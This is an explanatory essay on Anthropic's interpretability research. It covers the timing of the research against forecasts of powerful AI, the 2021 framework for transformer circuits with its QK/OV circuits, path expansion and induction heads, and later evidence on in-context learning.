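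The move from image networks to transformers was an early test of how well findings about one kind of network apply to another, and the signs in 2021 were mixed. Olah hoped that language models contained simplifying patterns like the rotated curve detectors, but he didn't yet know whether they did. He also noted that attention layers multiply pairs of vectors, which gives some of their circuits a quadratic form, and asked whether researchers would have to reason about these differently. The general ideas of features and circuits still applied to transformers, but knowing how an image network recognises a curve probably did little to explain how a language model completes a sentence.

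Amodei's expectation that developers would add to the transformer is also a problem for his bet. Rewarding a model for completing tasks may give it circuits that it would never have formed by predicting text. If it can search the web or run programs, its behaviour depends partly on things outside the network. Researchers could therefore understand the architecture perfectly but have studied a model without these additions.

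The bet on the architecture has nevertheless turned out well so far. Amodei noted in 2025 that developers usually used some variant of the transformer. In 2026 he told Patel that models were trained first on text prediction and then with reinforcement learning, much as he had anticipated in 2022. He also said that newer designs, including mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parts for each token), had changed the engineering so much that he no longer followed the details he had known in the days of GPT-3. The transformers of 2026 differ in design and training from those Anthropic first studied.

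### What half-finished research is worth

The example assumed that interpretability is useless until it is complete. Amodei rejected this in 2025, writing that every advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. Suppose instead that the programme is certain to go to plan and catches 9% of failures for each year of work, up to 90% after ten years. If begun in 2021, it would have run for six years by 2027 and would catch 54% of failures even if powerful AI arrived then. Averaged over all three dates, it would catch 81%, compared with 67.5% under the original assumption. If begun in 2026, its average would rise from 36% to about 57%.

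Research rarely progresses in such a straight line, but some partial results clearly had value. Olah gave the example of CLIP, the image-and-caption model. Researchers were far from understanding all of it, but they found neurons related to race, age, religion, mental health and pregnancy, among other things. They could also see what some of these neurons did. One that responded to Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. Most research on bias looked at a few familiar categories such as race and gender, so examining the neurons turned up problems that testers might not have looked for.

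Warnings require even less from interpretability. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if AI safety was practically impossible, its job would be to gather evidence of this and alert the world. But a hopeless situation might look just like a good one until very powerful systems exist. Telling them apart seemed to Anthropic "merely very difficult" with interpretability and nearly impossible without it. A single clear case might be enough for a warning. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he could be persuaded alignment was very hard by looking inside models and seeing that training moved problems around instead of removing them. He also said that interpretability was not "anywhere near up to the task" of certifying that a model was safe.

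The main weakness of the case for partial results is that they can warn of danger but can't certify safety. Researchers who understand a tenth of a model may find something dangerous there, but if they find nothing, the danger may be in the other nine tenths. Even the part they have studied may be ambiguous. Olah imagined an auditor who finds that a neuron for "female" excites one for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor", which looks like bias. But if the "female" neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the "nurse" neuron also responds to cars and waterfalls, the connection between them might only reflect the fact that cars have wheels.

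Patel also asked Amodei why knowledge of many small circuits should reveal whether a model wants to harm people. Economists who separately study restaurants, tourism and bakeries, he said, may still have no idea whether a recession is coming. Amodei thought this was the right question to ask. He hoped researchers could recognise broad features without knowing every detail, such as when a model's internal plans differed greatly from what it professed. He compared this to brain scans, which can predict better than chance whether someone is a psychopath. He still wanted his researchers to study circuits at the lowest level they could, because he thought broad understanding had to be built from specific discoveries.

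This is a reasonable research strategy, but it makes the timing worse. Safety decisions require the broad features, which on Amodei's account come after a lot of detailed work. Looking for general patterns also carries a risk. AI Frontiers quotes Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who found that people who try to explain things tend to look for such patterns and may overlook exceptions. A dangerous behaviour that a model shows only in rare circumstances is such an exception.

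### Could AI speed up the research?

AI systems might also speed up slow research by doing part of the work, so interpretability could take less than the decade it seemed to need in 2021. But this was probably not much of a reason for the original choice. Amodei told Patel in August 2023 that strong models had proved useful for interpreting weaker ones, and that three years earlier he hadn't expected them to be so useful for this. Olah did consider automation in 2021, writing that it might ultimately be crucial for applying interpretability to very large models but was hard to study at the time.

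By 2025 Anthropic was using AI to list and describe the features its researchers had found in models. AI was also beginning to speed up other research. In early 2026 Amodei told Patel that, by his rough estimate, coding models made overall progress 15 to 20% faster, up from perhaps 5% six months before. He expected the effect to keep growing. His estimate covers AI development as a whole, so it doesn't show how much faster interpretability research had become.

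Faster research later weakens the case for starting early. In the all-or-nothing version of the example, if AI doubles the speed of interpretability research from 2026, a programme begun that year finishes its ten years of work in 2031. One begun in 2021 has five years of work left in 2026 and finishes in mid-2028. Both finish too late for powerful AI in 2027 but in time for it in 2032 or 2040, so the five-year head start doesn't improve the 75% chance of being in time.

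But AI that helps interpretability researchers will also help the people who build more powerful models. If it doubles their speed too, the possible arrival dates move from 2027, 2032 and 2040 to the middle of 2026, 2029 and 2033. The programme begun in 2021 is still ready in 75% of cases, but the one begun in 2026 is back to 40%. Speeding up both kinds of research equally makes both finish sooner without changing which finishes first.

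Automation therefore makes up for a late start only if it speeds up interpretability more than capabilities, and it isn't obvious that it does. Software engineering was the first thing that AI sped up noticeably, and both kinds of research depend on it. The most powerful model poses a further problem, because no stronger model exists to interpret it. If researchers ask it to help explain itself or its equals, they have to trust the system they are trying to check. On the other hand, somebody had to work out what a feature in a language model was, and how to find one, before an AI system could label millions of them. This is perhaps the best remaining argument for the early start, although it is a better argument for a small team working on foundations than for a large one examining neurons by hand.

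### The 2025 forecasts

Amodei discussed the timing problem most openly in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like an MRI scan for AI, a reliable check-up that would reveal whether a model tended to lie, sought power or had other serious flaws. At the current rate of progress, he would "bet strongly" on reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which would leave three to nine years in which powerful AI existed without reliable scans. He called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

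He then gave Anthropic the goal of reaching the stage where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. At first sight this contradicts the forecast of 5 to 10 years. The standards are a little different, since detecting most problems in the models of 2027 is easier than diagnosing even very advanced AI. A goal is also something to aim for, and Amodei did not say how likely Anthropic was to reach it. Still, it is hard to see how the company could meet it at the rate of progress behind his forecast, so the goal probably assumed that the research would speed up. (Whether it is on course depends on how well the methods now work in practice.)

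Amodei's first proposal was to put more people on the problem. He said Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in start-ups that worked on it. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more too, and warned them that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. He also appealed to academics, especially neuroscientists, who would find it far easier to collect data from artificial networks than from brains.

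His second proposal was a transparency law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. He did not want governments to require the tests themselves, because the methods were so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what to mandate. Disclosure might help companies learn from one another and put some pressure on those that did little, but it would not directly give researchers more time.

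Amodei had long wanted the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to keep democracies ahead of autocracies. He now added that well-enforced export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they might use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He expected that without this lead, the United States and China would reach powerful AI at the same time, and competition between them would rule out any slowdown.

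By his own figures, this would not have been enough. If powerful AI was otherwise due in 2027, a pause of the full two years would have lasted until 2029, and his forecast for reliable scans began in 2030. The timing looks somewhat better with the estimate he gave Patel in early 2026, when his hunch was that powerful AI was one to three years away. If it were otherwise due in 2029, a delay of a year or two would be just long enough for reliable scans to arrive first, at the most optimistic end of his forecast.

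The larger difficulty is whether anyone would slow down. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that he was "quite skeptical" of any slowdown for safety, even among companies in democratic countries, because AI was worth so much money. He had sounded more hopeful in 2023, when he told Patel that serious danger might lead companies or governments to scale more slowly, and that Anthropic would support this. One critic in the online discussion of Anthropic's 2023 essay argued that the company should already have stopped scaling to work out how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The critic saw little reason to expect Anthropic to understand stronger models if it could not explain the abilities of existing ones.

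Amodei allowed one exception in the 2025 footnote. He thought a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence emerged that autonomous AI was dangerous, and that this evidence would most likely come from interpretability. The research might therefore get the extra time it needed, but only if it produced such evidence before it was finished.

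## How does the 2021 framework take a transformer apart?

Anthropic published its first interpretability paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, on 22 December 2021. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) rewrote the equations of a transformer as a sum of separate paths, each leading from the input tokens to the prediction of the next token. They then followed these paths through several very small models.

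Olah led the project and drafted the text. The paper also credits especially important insights to Dario Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish, who were better known for scaling, so the project drew on people beyond the company's interpretability specialists.

### Why start with such small models?

GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues studied simpler models with no MLP layers and only zero, one or two attention layers. They hoped to find simple patterns that they would later recognise in larger models. Attention was also the newer problem, because the image networks Olah had studied had neurons but nothing like an attention head.

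The team made this choice partly because it had also tried to understand MLP layers and made much less progress, a gap it called "a major weakness of our work".

Most of the models had 12 heads in each layer, a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position and room for 2,048 tokens. Elhage and colleagues say that experiments on large models informed the framework and that the small models mainly illustrated it. This gives Olah's argument about access to large models a bit more support than the toy models alone do, but the paper presents almost none of those experiments, so readers can't tell how much they shaped the framework.

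Engineers usually write a transformer's equations in the form that computers run fastest, which is unlikely to be the easiest to understand. The framework consists largely of rewriting these equations in equivalent forms that are slower to run but clearer. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already noticed much of the mathematics, including the expansion into paths. Their own contribution was to use it for reverse engineering.

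### The residual stream as a shared channel

Elhage and colleagues treated the residual stream, the running sum at each token's position, as a communication channel between layers. The stream does no processing of its own. A layer reads it by multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, and writes to it by adding another vector. After two layers, the vector at a given position is

x_2 = x_0 + (what layer 1 added) + (what layer 2 added)

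where x_0 is the embedding of the token at that position.

Because these parts are only added together, researchers can trace each one separately. For example, they can measure how strongly layer 10 responds to layer 2's output by multiplying layer 2's output weights by layer 10's input weights, leaving out the seven layers in between. Elhage and colleagues called the product "virtual weights" because it acts like a direct connection between the two layers.

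Layers can also send each other different information along different directions in the stream. A head that works with 64 numbers can write to only a 64-dimensional part of a 768-dimensional stream, so two heads can easily write to parts that don't overlap. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The team saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, which would free space for other information.

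Space in the stream does seem scarce. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and they can reach the last 25 only through the stream. The individual numbers in the stream also have no meaning by themselves, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads or writes it would change every number without changing the model's behavior. For these reasons Elhage and colleagues mostly avoided interpreting the stream's contents and instead studied the weights that connect one part of the model to another.

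One complication is that real transformers rescale the vector each time a layer reads it, a step called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues absorbed most of this step into the neighbouring weights and treated the rest as a factor that changes how much each path contributes from one text to the next.

Later research supports the idea that the stream acts as a channel between layers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, report that layers in two language models write features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read. In GPT-2, a three-dimensional subspace recorded the positions of items in a list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still explain transformers in terms of the additive stream in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, though they note that newer models have changed the design of both attention and MLP layers.

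### Why attention heads add independently

The heads in an attention layer are less entangled than the usual description suggests. In that description, the layer stacks the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix, because computers can do that quickly.

If two heads produce the single numbers 3 and 5, and the output matrix is one row of weights, 2 and 4, the stacked calculation gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. The first head contributes 6 and the second 20, and neither contribution depends on the other head. The same holds for large matrices. If researchers cut the output matrix into one block per head, the layer's output is the sum of the heads' results, each multiplied by its own block.

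Heads in the same layer also run in parallel, so none of them can read another's output. The heads within a layer can therefore be studied one at a time without approximation.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Each head has four weight matrices. At the current position, i, the head computes a query, W_Q x_i. At every position j up to and including i, it computes a key, W_K x_j. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score. The head exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, just as the model does with logits, to get weights that add up to 1. A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j.

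The head then multiplies each x_j by a third matrix, W_V, and averages the results using these weights. It multiplies this average by W_O and adds the result to the stream at position i.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices really act as two pairs:

score(i, j) = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

Here h(x)_i is what the head adds at position i, Σ_j is a sum over all positions j, and a raised T means the transpose of a vector or matrix, with its rows and columns swapped. The product W_Q^T W_K, or W_QK, determines where the head attends, and W_O W_V, or W_OV, determines what it copies from there. The paper calls the corresponding calculations the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

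Where a head attends can be studied separately from what information it moves. Suppose a researcher runs an attention-only model twice on the same text, recording every head's attention weights in the first run and making the heads reuse those weights in the second. The logits are the same, but in the second run they are a linear function of the tokens, which is far easier to analyse. This works because, apart from layer normalisation, the only nonlinear part of an attention-only model is the choice of where to attend.

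### From zero layers to one

A transformer with no layers can only convert a token into a vector and then convert that vector into logits:

T = W_U W_E

W_E is the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which turns a vector into one logit for each possible next token. With no layers between them, the prediction after "Barack" can depend only on "Barack", so training can at best make the product W_U W_E approximate bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. "Obama" would get a high logit after "Barack".

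A model with one attention layer has one more step in the middle:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

The calculation runs from right to left. The model embeds the tokens, adds what the heads contribute, and then computes logits. Multiplying out the brackets, as in a(1 + b)c = ac + abc, gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | The transformer as a whole, from tokens to logits |
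| Id | The identity, which changes nothing. To the left of ⊗, it means that no information moves between positions |
| A^h | The table of attention weights of head h, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can attend to |
| W_OV^h | The matrix that determines what head h copies |
| Σ_h | A sum over all the heads in the layer |
| ⊗ | The tensor product, which combines two operations. The one on the left mixes positions, and the one on the right acts on the vector at each position |

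Elhage and colleagues called this path expansion. A model with 12 heads becomes a sum of 13 terms. In the direct path, Id ⊗ W_U W_E, a token's embedding goes straight down the residual stream to the output, as it does in the model with no layers, so this path can contribute only bigram statistics. In each of the other terms, the model embeds an earlier token, one head moves information from it to the current position, and the model converts that information into logits.

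The matrix W_U W_OV^h W_E maps tokens to tokens, so people can read it as a table. It lists how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. A similar table, W_E^T W_QK^h W_E, gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier one. Researchers can find out what an attention-only model has learned by looking up the largest entries in these tables, without running the model.

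Each use of a head involves three tokens: an earlier one that the head attends to, the current one, and the next one, which the head makes more or less likely. Elhage and colleagues called this combination a skip-trigram because it is three tokens with a gap after the first. For example, if "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", one head makes "nes" more likely to come next, as in "Knesset", the Israeli parliament.

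Most heads in the one-layer models use much of their capacity for copying. They attend to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raise the probability that the model predicts it. Some can copy a word even when the tokenizer splits it differently the second time. The name "Ralph" is usually one token when a space comes before it, but at the start of a paragraph it becomes two, "R" and "alph". These heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". Copying is a primitive form of in-context learning, since the model uses earlier text to improve its predictions.

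The skip-trigram description leaves out how earlier tokens compete for attention, since the attention weights have to add up to 1. If one token has a score of 3 and nine others have scores of 0, the first gets about 69% of the attention. Adding a token with a score of 8 cuts that share to below 1%. If the head copies nothing useful from the high-scoring token, that token in effect switches the head off. No list of skip-trigrams with fixed strengths can express this. Elhage and colleagues mention the competition in a footnote, but readers of the tables must allow for it throughout.

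### "Keep in mind" and "keep at bay"

The tables also show a kind of mistake that follows from how heads work. For example, one head may help to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", where other words may come between "keep" and the rest. When the current token is "in" or "at", the head attends back to "keep" and raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay", so it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

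Suppose the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.5 when the current token is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at". Attending fully to "keep" would add 4 to the logit of "mind" and 3 to the logit of "bay". These numbers are invented, but the way they combine is not. The head's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by the entry in its OV table:

| Current token | Added to the logit of "mind" | Added to the logit of "bay" |
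|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| at | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |

The head makes "keep at mind" and "keep in bay" more likely along with the correct phrases. After "at", it favours "mind" over "bay". Changing the numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because the current token affects only how much the head attends to "keep". The ratio between the amounts added to "mind" and "bay" depends only on "keep", so it is 4 to 3 whatever the current token is.

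In general, if a is the earlier token, b the current one and c the next, a head can represent only functions of the form

f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b) × f_2(a, c)

It could separate the two idioms only if it also had a function relating b and c. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they searched the tables, although they say they chose their published examples partly because they were interesting.

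This is a small case of predicting a flaw from a model's weights. Researchers could find the error without first thinking to test "keep at mind", as the founders hoped interpretability would allow. But the prediction concerns only one head, and the rest of the model may compensate. For example, the direct path could lower the logit of "mind" after every "at", which would do little harm because "at mind" is rare. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much these errors worsened the models' predictions, and they left open whether larger models make them too.

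### A test for copying

Each table has about 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, so looking for interesting entries is slow and rather subjective. Elhage and colleagues wanted a number that would indicate whether a head mainly copies, so they used eigenvalues. If Mv = λv for a matrix M and a nonzero vector v, then v is an eigenvector of M and λ is its eigenvalue. Multiplying v by M only stretches or shrinks it, and reverses it if λ is negative.

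Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "cat" and "dog", and attending to either one adds 3 to its own logit and 1 to the other's. The table of these effects has eigenvalues 4 and 2, both positive. If attending to either token instead adds 1 only to the other's logit, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. In a full vocabulary, a positive eigenvalue means roughly that the tokens in some group, such as plural nouns, make one another more likely.

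A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model had mostly positive eigenvalues. The researchers reached a similar conclusion when they read the tables themselves.

A head can pass this test even if attending to a token lowers that token's own logit. Suppose attending to "cat" lowers the logit of "cat" by 1 and that of "dog" by 2, while attending to "dog" raises the logit of "cat" by 3 and that of "dog" by 4. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, so the head passes. Elhage and colleagues knew such cases were possible and considered positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying, not proof.

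### How heads in two layers work together

A second layer would be of limited interest if it only added more skip-trigrams. But its heads read a stream that the first layer has already changed, so the output of an earlier head can affect a later one. Elhage and colleagues called this composition. It takes three forms, depending on which of the later head's inputs changes:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries, and so where it attends from a given position.
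- In K-composition, the earlier head's output affects the later head's keys, and so which positions attract its attention.
- In V-composition, the earlier head's output affects the later head's values, and so what it copies.

V-composition amounts to moving information twice. If two heads in succession each copy from the previous token, together they copy from two tokens back. The path expansion of a two-layer model has a term for every such pair:

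(A^h2 A^h1) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E)

where h1 is a head in the first layer and h2 a head in the second. Elhage and colleagues called these pairs virtual attention heads. With 12 heads per layer, the expansion has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair, or 169 altogether.

They then checked whether the 144 pairs mattered in practice. They recorded the attention weights and reran the model with those weights fixed, while limiting how many heads information could pass through in succession. Even taken together, the virtual heads had only a small effect on the loss, while single heads in the second layer had a larger one.

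Because the researchers had fixed the attention weights, this experiment could rule out only V-composition. Q- and K-composition change those weights, and what was new in the two-layer model came from K-composition.

### How an induction head works

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Olah discovered these heads, and "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" illustrates them with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where the name "Dursley" recurs. Tokenizers commonly split the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". If a model has read "Mr Dursley met Mrs Durs", an induction head can find the earlier "urs" and predict that "ley" comes next.

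A head in the first layer attends from every position to the one before it and copies information about that token. It can do this for any text, because the model gives its heads information about position when they compute queries and keys. After the first layer, each position therefore contains information about two tokens, its own and the previous one. The head in the second layer builds its keys from the previous token and its query from the current one, which is "urs":

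| Position | Token | Previous token, used for the key | Matches the query "urs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mr | – | No |
| 2 | D | Mr | No |
| 3 | urs | D | No |
| 4 | ley | urs | Yes |
| 5 | met | ley | No |
| 6 | Mrs | met | No |
| 7 | D | Mrs | No |
| 8 | urs | D | No |

The query matches the key at position 4, so the second head attends there. Its OV circuit copies the token at that position, "ley", and raises that token's logit as the next token. If the keys came from the tokens themselves, the best matches would be at positions 3 and 8, and the head would copy "urs" instead. When an induction head finds no match, it attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds almost nothing.

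In symbols, the relevant part of the second head's score between the current position i and an earlier position j is

(W_E t_i)^T W_QK^h2 (W_OV^h1 W_E t_(j−1))

Here t_i is the current token and t_(j−1) is the token just before position j. The right-hand bracket is what the previous-token head wrote at position j. If the matrices in between give high scores to identical tokens, the expression is large when the token before position j matches the current one.

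Induction heads do a different kind of in-context learning from the one-layer model's copying. A one-layer head that predicts "ley" after "urs" must have learned during training that the two go together. An induction head needs only one earlier example in the text, so it would also work for a name that never appeared in training. Elhage and colleagues wrote that two-layer models resemble a program running an algorithm more than a set of lookup tables.

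The example also shows why attention patterns alone can mislead. The previous-token head's main use becomes clear only from the weights that connect it to the second layer. A researcher who looked only at the head itself would see it attending one step back everywhere, and might conclude that it only helped with common pairs of words.

K-composition is still the usual explanation of how these heads arise, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as the typical mechanism. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes a different mechanism in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words anywhere in a text. A masked position has no current token from which to build a query, so an earlier head supplies the neighbouring token for both the query and the key, which combines Q- and K-composition. The framework's terms describe this case easily, although Elhage and colleagues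 developed them for models that process text from left to right.

### Can one layer do the same?

In the example, position 4 attracts attention because the first layer has stored information there about the preceding token, "urs". In a one-layer model, the key at position 4 contains no information about that token. This suggests that the algorithm needs two layers, and theorists have since made the argument precise.

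Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task as finding the most recent earlier occurrence of each token and giving the token that followed it. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this only if the product of its number of heads, the length of its vectors and the number of bits in each stored number grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the length of the vectors can stay fixed, and the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length.

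The proof treats the model as a way of sending a message. Sanford and colleagues construct a text containing many arbitrary bits, in which the position of an earlier question mark determines which bit is the correct answer. In a single layer, what each bit contributes to a head's average doesn't depend on whether the question mark is next to it. The average must therefore preserve every bit, since any of them could be the answer, and a small model can't hold that much information.

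The result describes how size grows with the length of the text and doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic's one-layer models lacked induction heads. With 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16 bits per number, the product is about 147,000, far more than the 2,048 tokens those models could read. Training may fail to find a solution that exists in principle. Sanford and colleagues report that other researchers found it hard to train one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

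*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers can also represent induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens. Earlier constructions had used three layers.

### Tests of the explanation

Attention patterns on a famous paragraph of English can't establish much about what a head does, because the head may have learned which words usually go together. Elhage and colleagues therefore gave the two-layer model a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times, so that ordinary statistics about language were useless. The induction heads still attended to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token. This is good evidence for what the heads do, since a table of likely word pairs could not produce this behaviour.

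A second check tested the explanation of how induction heads work. If it is right, an induction head's OV circuit should copy tokens, and the part of its QK circuit that involves the previous-token head should match identical tokens, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures. There is some risk of circularity because the researchers had picked these heads for their strong K-composition, but the check could still have failed, since strong composition could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues.

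Neither test shows that the explanation is complete. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, examined this in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, using another two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Their method takes every path that is unimportant according to the explanation and replaces its information with information from an unrelated text. If the explanation is right, the model should predict about as well as before.

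On tokens for which induction was likely to help, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received only unrelated text. The researchers then measured how much of this difference of 0.053 each explanation could recover:

| What the induction heads may use | Share of the difference recovered |
|---|---|
| The minimal explanation: keys from the previous-token head, queries and values from the token itself | 35% |
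| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for both queries and keys | 76% |
| Also the actual attention of the previous-token head and of heads that attend to copies of the same token | 91% |
| A more specific version, in which the same-token heads count as attending to the current token | 86% |

The simple explanation was therefore seriously incomplete for this model. When tested separately, its account of the values recovered 90%, that of the keys 79% and that of the queries only 51%. The heads copied much as the explanation describes, but they used more of the text to decide where to attend, perhaps because a match of two or three tokens is more reliable than a match of one. The Redwood researchers say the result didn't surprise them, and Anthropic researchers they asked to guess the figure came fairly close.

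The 2021 paper had already warned that induction heads could be more complicated than the minimal version. But it also said, incorrectly, that only one first-layer head in its two-layer model composed significantly with the second layer. Olah later corrected the diagram behind this claim. Anthropic's software had used a shortcut to measure the size of a product of matrices. A similar shortcut, reversing the order of multiplication, is valid for eigenvalues but not for this measure of size, so the diagram emphasized the pattern that induction heads require and filtered out other composition. The corrected diagram still shows that the previous-token head is important, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This fits well with what Redwood found in its own model.

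The core of the mechanism has held up in other models. For example, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that removing previous-token heads nearly eliminated induction in three larger pretrained models, although these models had performed induction less than 5% of the time on the test used before the removal.

### How much did the framework explain?

Elhage and colleagues asked whether they fully understood even a one-layer attention-only model. They concluded that they understood it only as someone can understand a huge database, by knowing how to look things up in it. The model can be written as 25 tables, one for the direct path and two for each of its 12 heads. Each table has 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, so together they contain 62.5 billion entries, although the model has only about 79 million parameters. No algorithm remains hidden, but the tables are too large for anyone to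 hold in their head. Shorter summaries, such as the eigenvalue test, leave out most of the detail.

The Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic published the paper, also has exercises in which readers write the weights of attention heads by hand to carry out simple algorithms. The exercises test whether readers understand how a head could work. They are easier than rebuilding a circuit that a network has learned, as Olah's team had done with curve detectors.

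Path expansion also becomes unwieldy in deeper models. A ten-layer attention-only model with 12 heads per layer has 120 heads, but its expansion contains 6,480 paths through two heads and 207,360 through three. Most of these paths may not matter, as in the two-layer model, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads would be more important in larger models.

MLP layers are the hardest part to analyze, because the expansion doesn't pass through them. If a neuron becomes active only when its input exceeds 1, and two paths each contribute 0.6, neither path activates it alone but the two together do, so there is no correct way to divide the result between them. The framework can still describe what feeds into a neuron in the first MLP layer, and how a neuron in the last one affects the logits. To follow what happens in between, researchers have to know what the neurons represent, and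 most neurons in language models proved hard to interpret.

The framework could cover at most a third of a standard transformer's parameters, because about two thirds are in the MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues thought the real share was smaller because many attention heads interact with MLP layers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) gives an example from a small transformer. It traced a version of an induction head that predicts the next state in a sequence from how often each state has followed the current one. The first attention layer had already gathered the current and previous states, which could have been enough for the standard mechanism, but the queries and keys of the second attention layer still depended on the MLP layer in between.

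## Do induction heads explain how models learn from their context?

Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads in a small research model with two layers and no MLPs. Less than three months later, in March 2022, Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning here means a model's improvement at prediction as it reads more of a text. Later research supports part of this claim. Induction heads seem to be the main way that models copy from earlier text, but they are probably not the main way that large models pick up a new task from examples.

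The team could not read the answer from the weights of a large model, because the 2021 framework did not cover MLP layers, so it gathered indirect evidence. It studied copies of 34 transformers saved at many points in training, and removed single attention heads more than 50,000 times. Most of the models had one to six layers, and some of these had no MLP layers. Six were ordinary language models that Anthropic also used for other projects, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

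Olah had first noticed an odd bump in the training loss of a two-layer model and connected it to in-context learning. Olsson did most of the research that followed. According to Olsson and colleagues, Dario Amodei suggested presenting the case as a series of separate arguments and collected some of the data.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean learning a task from a few examples, as GPT-3 did. Given "France: Paris, Italy: Rome, Japan:", a good model continues with "Tokyo" without being told that the task is to name capitals. Researchers measure this by counting correct answers.

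Olsson and colleagues used a broader meaning, which they took from Kaplan and colleagues' work on scaling laws. A model usually predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, because it has more to go on. They measured the improvement between two fixed points:

in-context learning score = (loss at token 50) − (loss at token 500)

Both losses are averages over many texts, measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. (The paper formally defines the score with the opposite sign but mostly discusses the results this way round.) A score of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct token is e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as high at token 500 as at token 50. A probability of 20% at token 50 would therefore rise to about 30% at token 500, compared with only about 23% for a score of 0.15.

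This measure doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks, and other pairs of positions gave similar results. But as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, it doesn't isolate any particular ability. A model could improve between tokens 50 and 500 because it has worked out the subject of the text, or just because names and phrases have started to recur.

The team also needed a definition of an induction head that worked for large models. As in 2021, it gave each model a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head now counted as an induction head if it attended to the token that induction would predict and raised that token's logit. In the small attention-only models, scores based on this behaviour agreed well with measurements from the weights.

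Olsson and colleagues suspected that in large models the same heads also go beyond this definition. The heads would find something similar to the current token and predict something similar to what came after it, which could let them do far more than repeat names.

### The phase change

In every model with more than one layer, the score jumped early in training. In the larger models, it stayed below 0.15 nats until the model had read about 2.5 billion tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly moved. The jump came somewhat earlier in the small models, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. Induction heads formed during the jump. The paper calls this the phase change, by analogy with ice melting.

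The change was also visible as a bump in the loss curve. The loss normally falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly fell faster, the only time in training that it did. A visible bump is a large effect, because the loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, and a new skill such as arithmetic would barely affect it. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

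Olsson and colleagues then used the opening of the first Harry Potter book to see which predictions had changed. After the phase change, models were much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which appears several times. They were worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, and an induction head would make the same error.

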